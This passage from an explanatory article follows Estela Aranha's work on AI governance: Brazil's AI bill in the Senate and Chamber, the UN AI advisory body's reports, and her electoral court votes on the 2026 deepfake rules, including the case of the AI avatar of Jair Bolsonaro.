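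Civil society groups defended the bill as a whole but objected to parts of it. The research group Data Privacy Brasil backed Gomes's text in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), a week before the Senate vote, but regretted setbacks for workers' rights. Others focused on policing. Pablo Nunes, who monitors the use of facial recognition, told the June debate that the technology had led to at least 17 wrongful detentions in Brazil, mostly of black people, and criticised the bill's many exceptions for it. Aranha did not discuss police facial recognition in either speech, a notable omission in 2023, when she represented the ministry that oversees the Federal Police.

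Her influence on the government's position is harder to establish. She said in June 2024 that she had taken part in the federal discussions while at the Secretariat of Digital Rights, but she credited four other officials with coordinating them: João Brant, who ran digital policy at Secom; Samara Castro; Vivian Mendes of the institutional relations secretariat; and Giselle Favetti of the office of the president's chief of staff. Her proposal on credit scoring wasn't hers alone. A Finance Ministry official had raised the subject earlier in the debate, and she said she had discussed the wording with that ministry.

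The government's position also changed after she left the ministry. According to a November 2024 commentary in Brasil de Fato, the government first pushed for stronger protection and then helped dismantle the proposal. Aranha may have been advising the Presidency by then, but no known document connects her to those negotiations.

The evidence for her influence is strongest for the bill's original design. She sat on the body that combined risk levels with individual rights, and she explained that choice to the Senate on the ministry's behalf. It is reasonable to infer from her post that she also persuaded the rest of the ministry to support it, but the speeches do not prove this. The design survived the Senate's cuts, and even FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, described the preliminary provisions of the Senate's text as a rights-based model.

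### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber in March 2025. A special committee took it up, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025). Canziani had been the rapporteur of PL 21/2020, the earlier bill based on principles. The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reported.

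The government then proposed a companion bill to create the national system of AI regulators (Jornal Empresas e Negócios, 2026). It probably did so because, under the Constitution, only the president can introduce bills that create or reorganise federal bodies. A senator's bill that gave a federal agency new powers could be challenged in court.

On 9 June 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out an early vote on the AI bill. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Ribeiro was still writing his report and that Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate consumer bill on AI later that month, with a right to human review and audits for discrimination. Some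 of the protections Aranha defended could therefore become law through the consumer bill.

The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, was still under discussion on 1 October, and there were no reports of a vote in October or November. The Chamber passed a major technology bill in early December, but it dealt with competition in digital markets, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. When the current legislature ends on 31 January 2027, the AI bill will survive because it came from the Senate, but the special committee will dissolve, and the new deputies may have to appoint another committee and rapporteur.

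## What has she done on AI at the United Nations and as an electoral judge?

Aranha has also worked on AI at two institutions that could act without waiting for Brazil's Congress. The UN advisory body could only make recommendations to governments. The Superior Electoral Court writes binding rules for election campaigns and punishes violations, so as a judge she votes directly on AI rules, which she could not do at the ministry.

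### The UN advisory body

António Guterres announced the UN's advisory body on AI on 26 October 2023 and asked it to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Aranha was the only Brazilian among the 39 members the UN listed. She sat with executives from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Sony, government officials from countries including Spain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and academics and campaigners.

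Members served in a personal capacity, so Aranha did not represent Brazil there. The final report recorded a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. Nobody can credit a particular passage to her without separate evidence.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023, described a "global governance deficit". The members found that a few companies in a few states controlled the development of AI and took most of the gains, while many communities in the global South had been largely missing from discussions about the rules. More than 2.6 billion people had no internet access, and only rich states and large technology companies had enough data, computing power and skilled staff to build AI. The members compared possible remedies with existing institutions, such as Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, and CERN, the European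 physics laboratory whose equipment many states share.

The final report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024. The members examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country.

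They made seven recommendations:

- an independent scientific panel, partly modelled on the UN's climate panel, to publish an annual report on what AI can do and what risks it carries;
- a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments would compare their rules and voluntarily report serious AI incidents;
- a standards exchange to keep a register of definitions, because standards bodies had not agreed on what words such as "fairness" and "safety" meant;
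- a network of centres to provide expertise, computing power and training data;
- a global fund to help countries that could not pay for these things themselves;
- a common framework for the data used to train AI;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to hold the other projects together.

None of these would have had the power to regulate a company or stop it from releasing a model. The members described their plan as "light" and "agile", and such a mixed group probably could not have agreed on anything stronger.

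The members complained in the report that hundreds of guides and sets of principles already existed and that compliance often depended on goodwill. Aranha had told Brazilian senators much the same in 2023, but the complaint was common in AI policy at the time, and the resemblance doesn't show that she wrote or changed the passage. The argument about developing countries likewise came from the body as a whole.

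### What governments adopted

Governments took up two of the seven recommendations fairly quickly. In September 2024 they agreed to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. They had been negotiating the Compact while the advisory body was still working, so the negotiations and the body's work may have influenced each other.

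The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The same resolution set up the dialogue, to be held once a year rather than twice, with the first session planned for Geneva in 2026. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States.

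The panel can tell governments what the evidence shows, and the dialogue gives the 118 excluded countries a place to discuss it, but neither can make a government change its laws. The more expensive proposals, for a fund and shared computing power, would have done more about the inequality that the members described, but the 2025 resolution did not establish either.

### The court's rules on AI in campaigns

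Brazilian law lets the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) issue detailed rules for each election. The court's main resolution on campaign propaganda dates from 2019. The court added rules on AI in 2024 and revised the text again for 2026 in *Resolução nº 23.755* (TSE, 2026). Its rapporteur was Kassio Nunes Marques, a Supreme Court justice who became the electoral court's president later that year. Aranha was on the bench in March 2026 and joined the unanimous vote for a companion resolution on complaints and the right of reply, according to the court's official journal (TSE, 2026).

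The rules treat three uses of AI differently:

- **Ordinary AI content.** Campaigns can use AI to make advertisements but must label them.
- **Chatbots and avatars.** Under the 2024 rules, a campaign could use an invented character to talk to voters if it warned them that the character was artificial. It could not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person, according to training slides from Mato Grosso's regional electoral court, TRE-MT.
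- **Deepfakes.** The court bans synthetic audio or video that imitates a person in order to help or harm a candidate. The 2024 wording applied even if the person had agreed to it.

A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the right to stand, or lose the office after winning it. *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (Fuzeira, 2026), published seven weeks before the vote, reports that some judges wanted a ban that covered even minor edits to images and sound, partly to avoid many lawsuits over borderline cases. Others disagreed about the punishment, and some preferred simple fines.

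Fernando Neisser, who teaches electoral law at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in São Paulo, had a different criticism. He told The Rio Times that the rules put the burden on social networks and required almost nothing of the companies that build the AI systems. If users, courts and the Federal Police struggle to recognise a fake, he asked, "how can we expect Instagram to detect it?" He has a point, but an electoral court is badly placed to regulate AI developers, whose products have many uses outside campaigns. Duties such as watermarking belong in a general law, and Congress had not finished PL 2338/2023 before Brazilians voted.

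### The avatar of Jair Bolsonaro

The most important test of the deepfake ban came before the official campaign began. In July 2026 the Liberal Party (PL) held a convention in São Paulo to nominate Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president. His father, Jair Bolsonaro, could not attend because he was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. The party showed a video in which an AI-made version of the former president endorsed his son.

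The avatar described itself as "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms", according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). It also said that "the future is Flávio Bolsonaro president", Correio Braziliense (2026) reported. The party streamed the convention online, so the audience was much larger than the crowd in the hall.

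Lula's Workers' Party and two allies, the PCdoB and the Greens, took the case to the electoral court, arguing that the video was an illegal deepfake and campaign propaganda released before the permitted date. Before the official campaign starts on 16 August, Brazilian politicians can seek support but cannot explicitly ask for votes. Flávio's lawyers replied that the video contained no such request and that a party was free to address its own members at its convention.

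Alexandre de Moraes raised another problem in the Supreme Court, where he supervised former president Jair Bolsonaro's sentence. Moraes wrote that if Bolsonaro had not authorised the use of his face and voice, the party and Flávio had disregarded a court order and might also have made an illegal deepfake. Voters could mistake the recording for a real one, or recognise the avatar and still wrongly believe that Bolsonaro had approved its words.

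### The ruling of 1 September

A week before the judgment, André Mendonça, a Supreme Court justice who also sits on the electoral court, proposed a way to narrow the ban. Fonseca (2026), in *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições*, reported that Mendonça wanted to reserve the word "deepfake" for audio and video realistic enough to seem authentic. Other AI content would normally need only a label.

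The court adopted much of this idea on 1 September. It set three criteria for an unlawful deepfake, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026):

1. AI or a similar technology produced or altered the content.
2. The content is realistic enough to confuse a voter.
3. It creates or alters the image or voice of a person, who may be living, dead or fictional.

Nunes Marques explained that cartoons, caricatures and stylised avatars would not count if nobody could mistake them for reality. Logos, and edits that only improve the picture or sound, would not count either. A campaign could therefore publish a labelled cartoon of Lula dancing, but not a lifelike video of a dead president endorsing him.

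It is less clear whether a label could make the lifelike video lawful. According to Terra, the test is whether the content could confuse a voter, and a prominent warning might prevent that. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) instead described content realistic enough to simulate a real recording, and a warning would not make the video less realistic. The second reading fits the rules better, because the court already requires labels on permitted AI content. If a label were always enough, the separate ban on deepfakes would add very little.

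The court also held that the ban applies only to campaign propaganda. For that reason, the judges voted four to three to reject the complaint against Flávio Bolsonaro and not to fine him.

Nunes Marques reasoned that the convention was a closed party event even though the party had broadcast it on YouTube. According to Abrão (2026), in *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*, he said a message of support to party members "is not necessarily the same as" propaganda aimed at the electorate. He also saw no sign that the party had used AI to get around electoral law. Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed with him.

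### How Aranha voted

Aranha dissented, along with Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who had chaired the Commission of Jurists when she sat on it in 2022. Their reasons partly differed, but according to Terra, all three held that even if the party could lawfully show the video at its convention, it could not stream it live on social media.

| Question | Nunes Marques and Mendonça | Aranha | Cueva and Azevedo Marques | Result |
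|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the deepfake ban cover only campaign propaganda? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 5–2 |
| Can a convention's message of support stay outside the rules on early propaganda when the party streams it? | Yes | No in this case | No in this case | Yes, 4–3 |
| Should the court punish Flávio Bolsonaro? | No | Yes | Yes | No, 4–3 |

The first row relies on Meio News, which named Cueva and Azevedo Marques as the only dissenters on that point. AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) instead described the 5–2 vote as being on the definition of a deepfake. Terra, too, reported objections to the definition from only these two judges. Cueva thought any synthetic content meant to help or harm a candidate should count, however unrealistic, and Azevedo Marques thought the existing resolution already imposed a broad ban. Aranha therefore appears to have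 accepted both Mendonça's realism test and the limit to propaganda.

Her disagreement with the majority was much narrower than the 4–3 result suggests. She and Nunes Marques differed over who the audience was when the party streamed its convention on YouTube. He thought the party was still talking to its members, while Aranha and the other dissenters thought the stream took the message to the public.

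The dissenters had the better argument about this video. A party that puts its nominee's famous father on a public stream wants voters to see him, and the line about "Flávio Bolsonaro president" is very close to a request for votes. The majority's rule also lets a party show millions of people in July a realistic deepfake that it could not use as an advertisement in September. But Nunes Marques was reasonably worried about certainty. Parties stream most of their large events, so if streaming alone turned a speech into propaganda, many ordinary convention speeches would become illegal too. The court left itself some room to rule differently in other cases by holding that judges must consider the content, language, audience and context each time.

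In mid-August, two weeks before the ruling, Aranha had warned about the spread of AI in politics and defended the voter's "right to authenticity", according to Meio News' *Ministra do TSE alerta para avanço da IA* (2026). The phrase most naturally means that voters should be able to tell whether a politician really said what they see and hear. It resembles the right to information she had defended in the Senate. Her vote fits this reading, since people watching the stream at home had as much interest in knowing what was real as people who saw an advertisement. But she did not go as far as Cueva, who would have banned even an obvious fake if it was meant to influence the election.

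### The dispute over her impartiality

Aranha's most disputed order concerned a televised debate, not AI. Globo, Brazil's largest television network, planned a presidential debate for 1 October in which it would show an empty, labelled lectern for any absent candidate and let the others put questions to that candidate. Lula's coalition objected, and Aranha ordered Globo to remove his lectern and prevent the questions. IstoÉ's *Ministra do TSE que decidiu sobre debate declarou voto em Lula em 2022* (2026) reported her reasons: attendance was optional, an absent candidate could not answer criticism, and repeated shots of an empty lectern would do more than inform viewers of his absence. Globo cancelled the debate hours before it was due to start and blamed late court decisions, including a Supreme Court order to admit another candidate, Renan Santos. Flávio Bolsonaro had also withdrawn. Critics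 then circulated a 2022 video in which Aranha said lawyers had "no other option" than Lula to stop authoritarianism. The video is a fair reason to examine her decisions closely. Her ban on the lectern is harder to defend than her ban on the questions, since voters have an interest in knowing who refused to debate. But her other rulings don't show a consistent preference for Lula. On 31 August she suspended one of his campaign's advertisements, which made accusations against Flávio, as Kusumoto (2026) reported in *A surpresa em decisão de ministra do TSE contra campanha de Lula*. In October she allowed a Flávio advertisement that linked Lula to rising violence and debt, because using such figures to criticise a government was part of political debate, according to Gullino (2026) in *Estela Aranha libera propaganda de Flávio que liga Lula a aumento*. By late November the criticism had turned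 into insults and death threats, which she described to her colleagues in open court.
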